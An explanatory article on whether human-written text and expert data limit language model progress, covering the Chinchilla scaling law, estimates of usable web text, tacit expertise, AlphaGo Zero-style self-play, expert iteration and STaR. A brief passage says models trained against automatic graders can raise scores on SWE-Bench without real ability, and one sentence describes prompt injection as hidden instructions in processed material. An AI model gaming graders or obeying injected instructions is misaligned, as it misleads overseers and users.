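# Does the supply of human expert data limit language models, and can self-generated data replace it?

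## How language models use training data, and what a shortage would mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote. Developers then train them further on worked examples, tasks and grading rules from paid specialists. Some researchers think the supply of this human material limits how capable the models can become, while others expect data generated by models to replace much of it.

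### Learning from text, from examples and from rewards

Developers measure training text in tokens, the units of text that a model processes and generates. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of three quarters of a word, or about four characters, per token. Spelling, capitals and spacing affect the split, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can be different tokens.

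*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the training of six open models. The largest processed 15.1 trillion tokens in its first stage of training, about as much text as 110 million novels of 100,000 words each.

This first stage is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary (about 250,000 tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model) a probability of coming next. The training program then compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. If the text runs "water boils at 100 degrees" and the next token is "Celsius", the program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, so that "Celsius" gets a slightly higher probability next time. Ordinary web pages will do as training data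 because the text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label anything. The model also learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because they all help it predict the next token. Towards the end of pretraining, many developers switch to more carefully chosen material. The K2-Horizon team trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens of long documents, code, reasoning and records of software agents at work, still using next-token prediction.

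A pretrained model is good at continuing text, but that doesn't necessarily make it helpful. It may well continue a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent, and works in two quite different ways.

Developers train a pretrained model further in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, someone writes a request together with a good response, and the model learns to predict the response token by token, as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes between RL from human feedback, where the score reflects which answers people prefer, and RL with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics and code. The K2-Horizon team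 used both supervised fine-tuning and RL for its largest model. It trained five copies with RL, one each in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, merged the copies into one model, and then fine-tuned that model on demonstrations to improve its remaining weak areas.

Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. Fine-tuning that K2-Horizon model took 330 billion tokens, about 2 percent as many as its pretraining. For Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining and 45 billion for post-training, less than 1 percent as many. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as highly labour-intensive, though synthetic data is making it less so.

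Training by example requires a person or model that can already do the task, while training by reward requires a task and a way to recognise success, and the model writes the attempts itself. A field can therefore easily have a shortage of good solutions without a shortage of good tests, or the reverse.

### What more text buys

How much does it matter if the text runs out? The usual starting point is a formula from 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text. Researchers call their result the Chinchilla scaling law, after the 70-billion-parameter model with which the team tested it:

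$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human writing is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by its finite training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, they give a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, with the data term about twice the size term.

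Now take a present-day model with 15 trillion tokens of training text and suppose that its developers could find 300 trillion. The data term becomes

$$\frac{410.7}{(1.5\times10^{13})^{0.28}} \approx 0.084 \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{410.7}{(3\times10^{14})^{0.28}} \approx 0.036$$

Training on twenty times as much text lowers the loss by about 0.048, which means the model gives the right token a probability about 5 percent higher on average. Another twentyfold increase would lower the loss by only about 0.02. The formula also does not give the effect of a lower loss on the model's abilities.

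Still, it makes the idea of a limit precise. If the text stays at 15 trillion tokens, the data term stays at 0.084 however large the model grows, so spending more computation on size brings smaller and smaller improvements. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so a hundredfold increase in computation requires ten times the text. In one of their projections, a model with 10 trillion parameters would be trained on 292 trillion tokens. That is about three-quarters of the usable stock of public human text, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated at roughly 400 trillion tokens in *Will we run out of data?*. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes leading developers as already moving from being limited by computation to being limited by data.

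The constants have not aged well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, and that the paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to matter when D is in the trillions. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to runs on another collection of web text and got about 0.35 for both exponents. The worked example comes out quite differently depending on whose numbers go in:

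| Constants | Data term at 15 trillion tokens | Data term at 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.084 | 0.036 |
| The same, with the unrounded exponent | 0.072 | 0.031 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.032 | 0.011 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.034 | 0.012 |

The extra 285 trillion tokens lower the predicted loss by only 0.021 with the refitted constants, less than half the original figure. Every row is an extrapolation, since the largest of the original runs used about 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the smaller amount in the table. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* that such fits constrain extrapolations only weakly. They took four published sets of training runs and looked for curves that match the data at least as well as the standard fit. When extended to 300 times the largest run's computation, those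 curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in how much computation they predicted for a given loss.

The recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters is more reliable than the scaling law's constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter, hardly changes after correcting for inconsistencies of up to 15 percent in the recorded model sizes. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues also gives about 20. It therefore seems safe to believe that the need for text grows with computation and that returns to text diminish, but precise estimates of a shortage's effect deserve much less trust.

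### Three kinds of shortage

The formula measures data only by the number of tokens, D. A trillion tokens of textbooks and a trillion tokens of forum arguments have the same D, so any difference between them has to appear in the constants. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, uses a finer division of data, which it credits to Herbie Bradley.

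A developer has a shortage of quantity when it needs more of the same kind of data it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or more coding exercises of the same difficulty. D measures only this kind of shortage.

A shortage of quality means that the data already contains a skill but lacks better demonstrations of it. For example, a model may have seen thousands of muddled attempts at hard mathematics problems. Careful step-by-step solutions by an expert would teach the same skill at a higher level. Throwing out the worst attempts might also do this, raising the quality of the data while reducing its quantity.

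A shortage of coverage means having no data on some skill. Forethought gives two examples: a developer may have nothing on how to operate the machines in a particular factory, or may have plenty of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of the steps an analyst took to build one. Gaps of the second kind are probably common, because people publish the results of their work much more often than the process. To address a similar gap, the K2-Horizon team produced written-out reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems, explaining that explicit reasoning is scarce in natural text.

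The remedies also differ. Crawling more of the web provides more data but does little to teach a skill that nobody writes about. Forethought uses this distinction to argue that data shortages will slow AI progress but not stop it.

Quality is the hardest of the three to define, and Villalobos and colleagues note that it has no accepted measure. They share the common intuition that a model trained on books would beat one trained on YouTube comments, and they provisionally call one dataset better than another of similar size if training on it gives higher performance. Xie, in *What is data quality?*, argues that quality depends on how the model will be used. The best data for writing code is not the best data for answering legal questions, so no text can have a quality score that holds for every purpose.

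Scoring documents one at a time for a single purpose also fails, because a document's worth depends on what else is in the collection. Xie imagines scoring every page on the web and keeping the top million. If the best page existed in a million copies, the collection would be that one page repeated a million times, and would be useless. Xie therefore assesses the quality of the whole process that generates the data, measuring it by how well a model scores on the relevant tasks after training on the output, with the model, the computation and the training method held fixed.

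Forethought uses "quality" slightly differently, to mean the level of skill on display. The two meanings usually agree. But a specialist's proof that skips every routine step displays great skill, and a small model might still learn more from a student's longer version that includes those steps. When the two meanings conflict, we have to judge quality by the trained model's performance, so a claim that some data is "high quality" is incomplete without a specified model and test.

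### Who wrote the data

Arguments about running out of data also depend on where the data comes from. Web data is text that developers collect in bulk from the public internet. Curated data is existing text that they select or filter for its value in training. Chinchilla's training mix had both. Two broad web collections supplied 55 percent of it, books 30 percent and Wikipedia 1 percent, and the model trained on the Wikipedia text more than three times. Expert data consists of demonstrations, tasks, answers and grading rules that skilled people make specifically for training, such as a financial model that a former banker builds step by step.

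Synthetic data is training data written by a model, whether the one being trained or another. Developers now use it in large amounts. The K2-Horizon corpus includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. For Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee AI, the data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion of those were rephrased web text, so most of that data was still based on human documents.

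Totals like these do not show whether models can do without people, because "synthetic" covers two very different situations. In distillation, a model trains on the output of another model, usually a stronger one. This works remarkably well, and some researchers have produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples written by a leading system. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot directly improve the best models. An experiment in which a small model improves by training on a large model's answers shows that ability can pass from one model to another, but it is not evidence that a model can improve itself.

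For that, the data has to be self-generated, meaning that the model in training, or one no more capable, wrote it without help from a stronger model. Real projects often mix such data with data from stronger models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the South Korean company SK Telecom, describes new synthetic pretraining data that came from both stronger open models and the company's own models. A better score after training on such a mixture could be due to either source. Two of the smaller K2-Horizon models, which tended to fall into repetitive loops, provide a clearer example on a small scale. The team collected examples of the loops from each model's own output and trained that model to avoid them, which fixed a fault but did not add a skill.

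Even self-generated data usually contains information from outside the model. When a model writes a hundred versions of a program and the developer keeps the one that passes a set of tests, the model wrote every line, but the tests add information it may not have had about which version runs correctly.

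## The case that human text and human expertise set the limit

The view that human output caps what language models can do combines three claims. People have written a limited amount of text, and developers may soon be using all the useful text. Progress therefore now depends on data that skilled people make specially for training. And because a model that imitates experts can't become much better than them, every new field will need its own experts. Some proponents accept only part of this argument.

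### How much usable text exists

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Villalobos and colleagues first published it in 2022 and revised it heavily in June 2024. The revised version starts from the indexed web, meaning the pages that a search engine can find:

$$S = N \times B \times T \times (1+g)^{t}$$

S is the stock of tokens, N is the number of pages, B is the average number of bytes of text per page, and T is the number of tokens per byte. The last factor accounts for growth at a yearly rate g over t years. The team estimated that Google's index holds 250 billion pages. Pages in Common Crawl, a free archive used to build most open web datasets, average 7,000 bytes of text, and a token is about four bytes. For 2024 that makes 250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4, or about 440 trillion tokens. The published figure is 510 trillion because the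 team ran a simulation over the plausible range of each quantity instead of multiplying the best guesses. The 95 percent interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mostly because the page count could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

Much of this text would do little for a model. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers can use 10 to 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss in performance. In one experiment they drew on, Marion and colleagues used standard filters to cut Common Crawl text to a fifth of its size, then got the best model by discarding half of what was left. Villalobos and colleagues then raised their estimate of the supply, because a model can gain from a second or third pass over the same text. The results of *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* suggested that repetition could multiply the value of a dataset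 by 3 to 15. Villalobos and colleagues used 3 to 5, because the top of that range would take an impractical number of passes.

For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens leaves 102 trillion, and if repetition triples their value, the total is 306 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues published an estimate of about 300 trillion effective tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. (The 400 trillion given earlier is the stock they projected for 2028.) On the 300 trillion estimate, the web has something like 100 trillion different tokens of good text, and the rest of the effective total comes from using them more than once.

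To forecast when developers would use all of it, the team gave equal weight to two projections. One continued the historical trend, in which the training sets of notable language models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. Starting from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, that gives about 330 trillion in 2028. The other started from C, the amount of computation that developers could afford for one training run. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and the Chinchilla ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, so C = 6 × (D/20) × D. Solving for the number of tokens gives:

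$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would use about 400 trillion tokens. The combined forecast gave a median date of 2028 for using up the stock, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. The stock would run out sooner if developers "overtrain" by training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, so that it is cheaper to run. At five times the recommended ratio, the stock would last until 2027, and at a hundred times, only until 2025.

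This forecast has changed since its 2022 version, in which developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. Researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than books and scientific papers, which multiplied the estimated stock by five. They also found that models can usefully train on the same text more than once, which multiplied it by another two to five. The size of the stock depends partly on what developers know how to use, so another discovery could move the date again.

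### Where training sets stand now

Many developers of leading closed models do not disclose the size of their training sets, so open models offer the best comparison. The figures below come from *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), an online table of disclosed training sets; Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*; a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *Inkling*; and the developers' technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

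| Model and developer | Date | Training tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| Llama 4 Scout, Meta | April 2025 | about 40 trillion, not only text | Stanford CRFM |
| Qwen3, Alibaba | May 2025 | 36 trillion | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
| GLM-5, Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | *synthetic pretraining tracker* |
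| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 trillion | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab | July 2026 | 45 trillion, including images, audio and video | Willison |
| Beam, Reflection | November 2026 | 23.8 trillion | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

The largest disclosed training set has 45 trillion tokens, some of which aren't text. That is 15 percent of Epoch's estimated stock of 300 trillion. The historical trend would have put the largest sets at about 58 trillion tokens by 2026. The largest disclosed size grew from 15.6 trillion to 45 trillion in two years, a factor of about 1.7 a year. At that pace it would reach 300 trillion in early 2030, which is later than the median forecast but well inside its range. No disclosed model fits the scenario in which heavy overtraining used up the web by 2025.

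Beam's training data may be a sign that good text is already scarce. Reflection drew the model's 23.8 trillion training tokens from only 13.7 trillion different ones, so Beam trained on each token 1.7 times on average. If the web really has 100 trillion good tokens, it is unclear why a developer would repeat 14 trillion. Perhaps Reflection could not collect the rest, or perhaps much less of the web is worth using by current standards than Epoch assumed. In the second case, good text is already short, even though the total supply is nowhere near running out. New web pages may not help much either, since some of them are machine-written. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced and templated pages for fear that they would degrade its models.

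Villalobos and colleagues did not think other sources of human text would help much. Social platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, which would delay the shortage by about a year and a half if companies could use all of it. But privacy law stands in the way, and rival companies hold the data. Paying people to write text in bulk is also impractical. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers could keep enlarging their models without adding text, and the Chinchilla formula suggests that this would bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computation before levelling off.

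In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, raised a similar worry at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Computing power keeps growing, he said, as transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, but "the data is not growing because we have but one internet". He called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said that the field had reached "peak data". The comparison is loose, because training on a text does not use it up, although text that adds something new does run out. Sutskever predicted the end of pretraining in its familiar form, but not the end of progress. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that he expected agents and synthetic data to come next.

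Epoch's researchers responded to their own forecast in much the same way. They expected a shortage of text to lead to investment in synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training, and thought these efforts would probably succeed.

### Progress through data made on purpose

Developers who can't get much more text can still get better text. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that much of the progress already comes from better data. He credits Anson Ho and Beren Millidge with the observation that models now get more ability out of the same computation largely because of better data, and less because of better algorithms.

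Forecasters often credit "algorithms" with all AI progress that doesn't come from computation, which hides the contribution of data. Alibaba's Qwen3 models of 2025, for instance, have nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 but perform far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from web pages with little filtering, while Qwen3's training set included a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering, much closer to the tasks on which developers compare models. Qwen3's training set was also about 18 times as large as Llama 2's, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity. A cleaner test would train an old design and a new one separately on old and new data, with the same computation each time.

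Some of this improvement resembles coaching for an exam. A model that has practised thousands of problems like those in a test will score higher than one that hasn't, even if both learn equally well, and nobody checks what the coached model has become worse at. If that explains much of the recent progress, high scores in mathematics and programming are weak evidence of ability in fields where nobody has prepared practice material.

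A growing share of the material comes from specialists. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, an effort Forethought identifies as Project Mercury. The practice resembles how engineers built expert systems in the 1980s, by interviewing doctors or geologists and writing down their knowledge as rules. Today's specialists instead supply worked examples, written reasoning and practice tasks, and the model learns the skill from those. Pessimists see the need for so much preparation as evidence that models don't learn a job the way a new employee does, without experts first laying out every part of it. Covering all human skills this way would be slow and very expensive, and there is no obvious point at which the model would start to manage without the experts.

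The best objection is compatible with nearly all of that description. A company could keep looking for valuable skills its models lack, make data for those skills and add it to the next training run. Over a decade or so, this might automate a large part of the economy even if models never learn as efficiently as people. Models already carry some skills over to tasks they weren't trained on, and they make some of the data themselves. Much depends on how much each skill costs to add and how well it carries over to other tasks, and developers publish little about either. A job may also be harder than the sum of its tasks, so a model could pass every separate exercise and still fail to run a project.

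### Tacit knowledge as the bottleneck

The founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, argue that experts' "tacit knowledge, skills, and experience are now the bottleneck to further AI progress" (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025, *Sweatshop data is over*). In their view, cheap contractors doing simple, repetitive labelling were enough to turn early models into useful assistants, but longer and more open-ended work needs a different kind of data.

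Tacit knowledge is what people can do but have never fully written down. The authors give the example of an infrastructure engineer, who has to keep large computer systems running when a part fails, demand grows or someone attacks them, and keep them consistent over months of changes. Rewarding a model for passing simple tests teaches it to write code that passes them, and as of July 2025 the authors found that AI coding tools routinely fell short of these other requirements. They propose training models in reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated workplaces or programs with tasks and graders. Full-time specialists would spend months building each one.

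They also compare DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero with OpenAI's GPT-3. AlphaGo Zero took more computation to train, yet it could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and produce code. The main difference was that AlphaGo Zero trained on games of Go and GPT-3 on human language. This is a good argument that data determines what a model can do, but a weaker one that data determines how well the model can do it. AlphaGo Zero started without any human games and became stronger than any human player, so a model can surpass humans at a narrow skill without learning from their examples.

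Mechanize sells the kind of data that its founders call the bottleneck, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. Tamay Besiroglu also co-wrote Epoch's estimate of the text supply before leaving to help run Mechanize, so the arguments for scarce text and for scarce expertise are less independent than they look. Still, buyers seem to agree with the sellers to some extent. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that a lack of expertise heavily limits the work. To train models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, he needs people who are very good at such attacks, and few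 are available to hire.

Developers have also found ways to use less of experts' time. For tasks that have no simple check, DeepSeek trains its model to grade its own attempts against written criteria. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this approach used only a small set of human annotations and produced better results than earlier methods.

### Why imitation might stop at the experts' level

Supervised fine-tuning shows the problem most clearly. Suppose that an expert in a given situation takes each possible next step y with probability p(y), and that the model assigns it probability q(y). The average loss in training is:

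$$-\sum_y p(y)\,\log q(y)$$

This is smallest when q equals p, so a perfect imitator takes the same steps as the expert with the same frequency, including the mistakes. Training gives no reward for a step better than any the expert would take.

A model can be more accurate than the individual experts it learned from. If three experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the majority answer is right 78 percent of the time. A model that has learned from many people can do something similar by giving its most probable answer, and it can also combine knowledge from different people that no single person has in full. But voting does not correct an error that every expert makes for the same reason, or produce a method that nobody has thought of.

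Forethought calls the limit the human-quality ceiling, meaning the quality of the best training data obtainable from human experts and the things they have built. Filtering removes text far below the ceiling, and hiring experts adds material close to it, but neither produces anything above it.

Reed adds that experts in one field do little to improve models in another. He believes that models become good at whatever they get to practise, and that for most valuable work developers have nothing for them to practise on. Programming is unusual because the code people post online is the work itself, not a description of it. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes, referring to the site where programmers share code and to a start-up's second large round of investment. He compares training on descriptions alone to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. More efficient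 learning would not help, because there are no examples to learn from.

Simulated practice has a related weakness. Whoever builds the simulation must know what counts as success, and for many jobs only customers, voters or courts can decide that. Reed notes that even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test made from real software problems. A company that trained its models against such graders without outside feedback might raise their scores without much improving their real ability.

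All this bears on how soon AI could transform the economy. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, predicts that once AI fully automates programming, it will take only about a year to surpass the best humans at every intellectual task. That leaves little time to collect data on each profession. If every field needs its own data, the pace depends on how fast companies can put models to work in hospitals, factories and law firms and learn from the results, and much of that happens at human speed. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, it would take months to gather enough recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and such delays would add several years to the process. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects developers to need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" in every field. A trajectory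 is the full record of the steps in attempting a task. The sceptics' estimates range from about five years to 20 or more, while the optimists expect months.

The argument from imitation does not apply to reinforcement learning, which can reward steps that no expert would have taken. On transfer between fields, Forethought's Tom Davidson replies that a training method may transfer well even if the model it produced does not, so a method that learns efficiently from a few examples in one field should do so in others. Both approaches still need some source of truth about the new field, and the two sides disagree about how much of it has to come from people.

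## The case that models can make their own training data

Expert examples limit how skilled a learner can become only if it learns by copying them. In 2017 and 2018, DeepMind reported programs that learned board games entirely from their own play and became stronger than any human player. People who expect self-generated data to replace much of the human data hope that language models can do something similar.

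### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's first strong program for the board game Go, AlphaGo, learned to predict human experts' moves before it practised against itself, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves instead of human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

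The team also trained the same kind of network on human games alone. That network was stronger at first and stayed better at predicting human experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero played better than it within 24 hours. In Go, at least, learning only from experts limited how strong the network could become.

AlphaGo Zero learned from a slower, stronger version of itself. Before each move, the program explored 1,600 lines of play, using its neural network to guess which moves were promising and who was winning. This search usually found a better move than the network's first guess. The training program then adjusted the network to reduce the following quantity (plus a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large):

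$$(z-v)^2-\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log q(y)$$

Here v is the network's prediction of the result and z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The network gives move y a probability q(y), and the search gives it π(y). The second term is the same imitation loss that limits a model to the level of its experts, except that the network imitates the search instead of an expert. A better network also makes the search better, so this limit rises after every round. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75 percent chance of winning, the finished program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

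AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In the final evaluation, reported in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It also won 91.2 percent of its games against the shogi champion program Elmo and 61 percent against AlphaGo Zero. Computation replaced human games, and the first version of the experiment used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and only 64, of a newer type, to train the networks (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

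Three features of Go made this possible. The rules are exact, so a program can work out the position after any move. Simulation requires only computation, so the program can play millions of games. And every game has a clear winner, given the right scoring rule. The usual human scoring methods don't give a definite result if a game stops before the players have settled their borders, as beginners' games often do, so AlphaGo Zero was trained with a scoring rule that works for any final position. Go's symmetry also helped, since a rotated board is an equally good training example, but it probably wasn't essential, because AlphaZero mastered chess and shogi without it.

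Few jobs have any of these three features. AlphaZero's skill was also narrow. It needed a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on both programs, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want to extend this kind of learning beyond games. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) divides recent AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, programs mastered closed problems with clear rewards. The era of human data brought language models with a very wide range of abilities, but the field lost "an agent's ability to self-discover its own knowledge". Silver and Sutton expect the coming era of experience to combine that ability with the breadth of language models.

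Silver and Sutton use "experience" to mean data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment, or, as Sutton put it in a 2025 lecture quoted in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, "the data you get when you interact with the world". Much of what developers call synthetic data does not fit this definition. They think an improving agent would quickly outgrow any fixed procedure for generating data, so the data has to improve as the agent does. By that reasoning, rephrasing the web once would not be enough, however well it was done.

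Silver and Sutton predict that agents will learn over months or years instead of within one conversation, and will act through software, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as dialogue. They also expect agents to find ways of reasoning that don't imitate human thought. Their most important prediction for the question of human data is that rewards will come from the consequences of an action, not from an expert's opinion of it beforehand. If an expert scores cake recipes by reading them, the agent can never discover a good recipe that the expert wrongly dislikes. Someone who eats the cake and says whether it tastes good provides what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward, so people still matter as part of the environment. Other grounded rewards might be exam results, the measured strength of a new material, or a user's heart rate and sleep.

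They argue that without such contact with the world, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from the first explanation to the second by making hypotheses and testing them.

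Silver and Sutton's best evidence from outside games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more using a proof checker.

The rest of the essay is closer to a manifesto. Silver and Sutton say that progress from human data is demonstrably slowing but don't measure the slowdown, and their health and education assistants are hypothetical. Real-world signals can also mislead. Exercise lowers a person's resting heart rate, but so do some drugs, and a reward based only on heart rate would not favor exercise. Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback adjust the reward as the agent learns. They also accept that physical experience takes time, since a new drug needs trials however well an AI designed it. Their view on this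 is similar to that of Reed, who expects each new field to take years.

### Sample, check, train, repeat

Language models can use the same idea because checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, a test suite can check a program that took days to write, and a proof checker can verify a proof that nobody had known how to find.

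Suppose that a model has 1,000 mathematics problems and solves each with probability 10 percent. The developer lets it try each problem 50 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is correct is:

$$1-(1-0.1)^{50}\approx 0.995$$

The model will therefore solve about 995 of the problems at least once, and about 5 of its 50 attempts at a typical problem will be right. A verifier, meaning any procedure that checks answers, keeps those 5 and discards the other 45. This gives the developer about 5,000 correct solutions to train the model on, even though the model is wrong nine times out of ten. If the training works, the model will more often solve problems on the first try that used to take it many attempts.

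Then the developer repeats the process with the improved model. If the old model solved a problem 1 percent of the time, it had a 39 percent chance of solving it at least once in 50 tries. If practice on other problems raises the success rate to 5 percent, that chance becomes 92 percent, and the next training set will include problems that the last one mostly missed. RL experiments are needed to show how far this goes in real models.

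A model can also think longer about one attempt instead of making many. Either way, the extra computation produces better answers than the model usually gives, and training then lets it produce them with less computation.

### Expert iteration, STaR and amplification

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named this method expert iteration. They developed it independently of AlphaGo Zero and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. A slow tree search serves as the expert, and a fast neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate it and then guides the next search. With a trained apprentice, the search won 97 percent of games against the same search without one. The apprentice made each search take about twice as long, but doubling the unguided search's effort would have raised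 its win rate to only 56 percent.

An apprentice that imitates its expert perfectly can only match it, so the gap between them limits what the apprentice can gain in one round. Progress over many rounds depends on the expert becoming stronger than the apprentice again. This worked in Hex, where later apprentices comfortably beat the experts from earlier rounds, even though the apprentices did not use search.

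For language models, the best-known early version is the Self-Taught Reasoner, or *STaR*. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The dataset gave the correct answers but no reasoning. They showed the model 10 worked examples and had it write out its reasoning for every question. They kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the new model to write the next batch of reasoning.

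The model learned nothing from the questions it got wrong, so it eventually stopped improving. Zelikman and colleagues then gave it the correct answer to each of those questions as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to that answer. They removed the hint before training the model on the reasoning, as if it had solved the question unaided.

| Training method | Accuracy on everyday-knowledge questions |
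|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples, no further training | 36.6% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on the answers alone | 60.0% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, 30 times larger, fine-tuned on the answers alone | 73.0% |

STaR let a model nearly match one thirty times its size by using reasoning that the model wrote itself, though people had written every question and chosen every correct answer. On school mathematics, accuracy more than tripled, from 3.1 to 10.7 percent, but the model still failed almost nine problems in ten. A later version, V-STaR, also used the rejected solutions to train a verifier. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, this improved accuracy on mathematics and programming tests by a further 4 to 17 percent.

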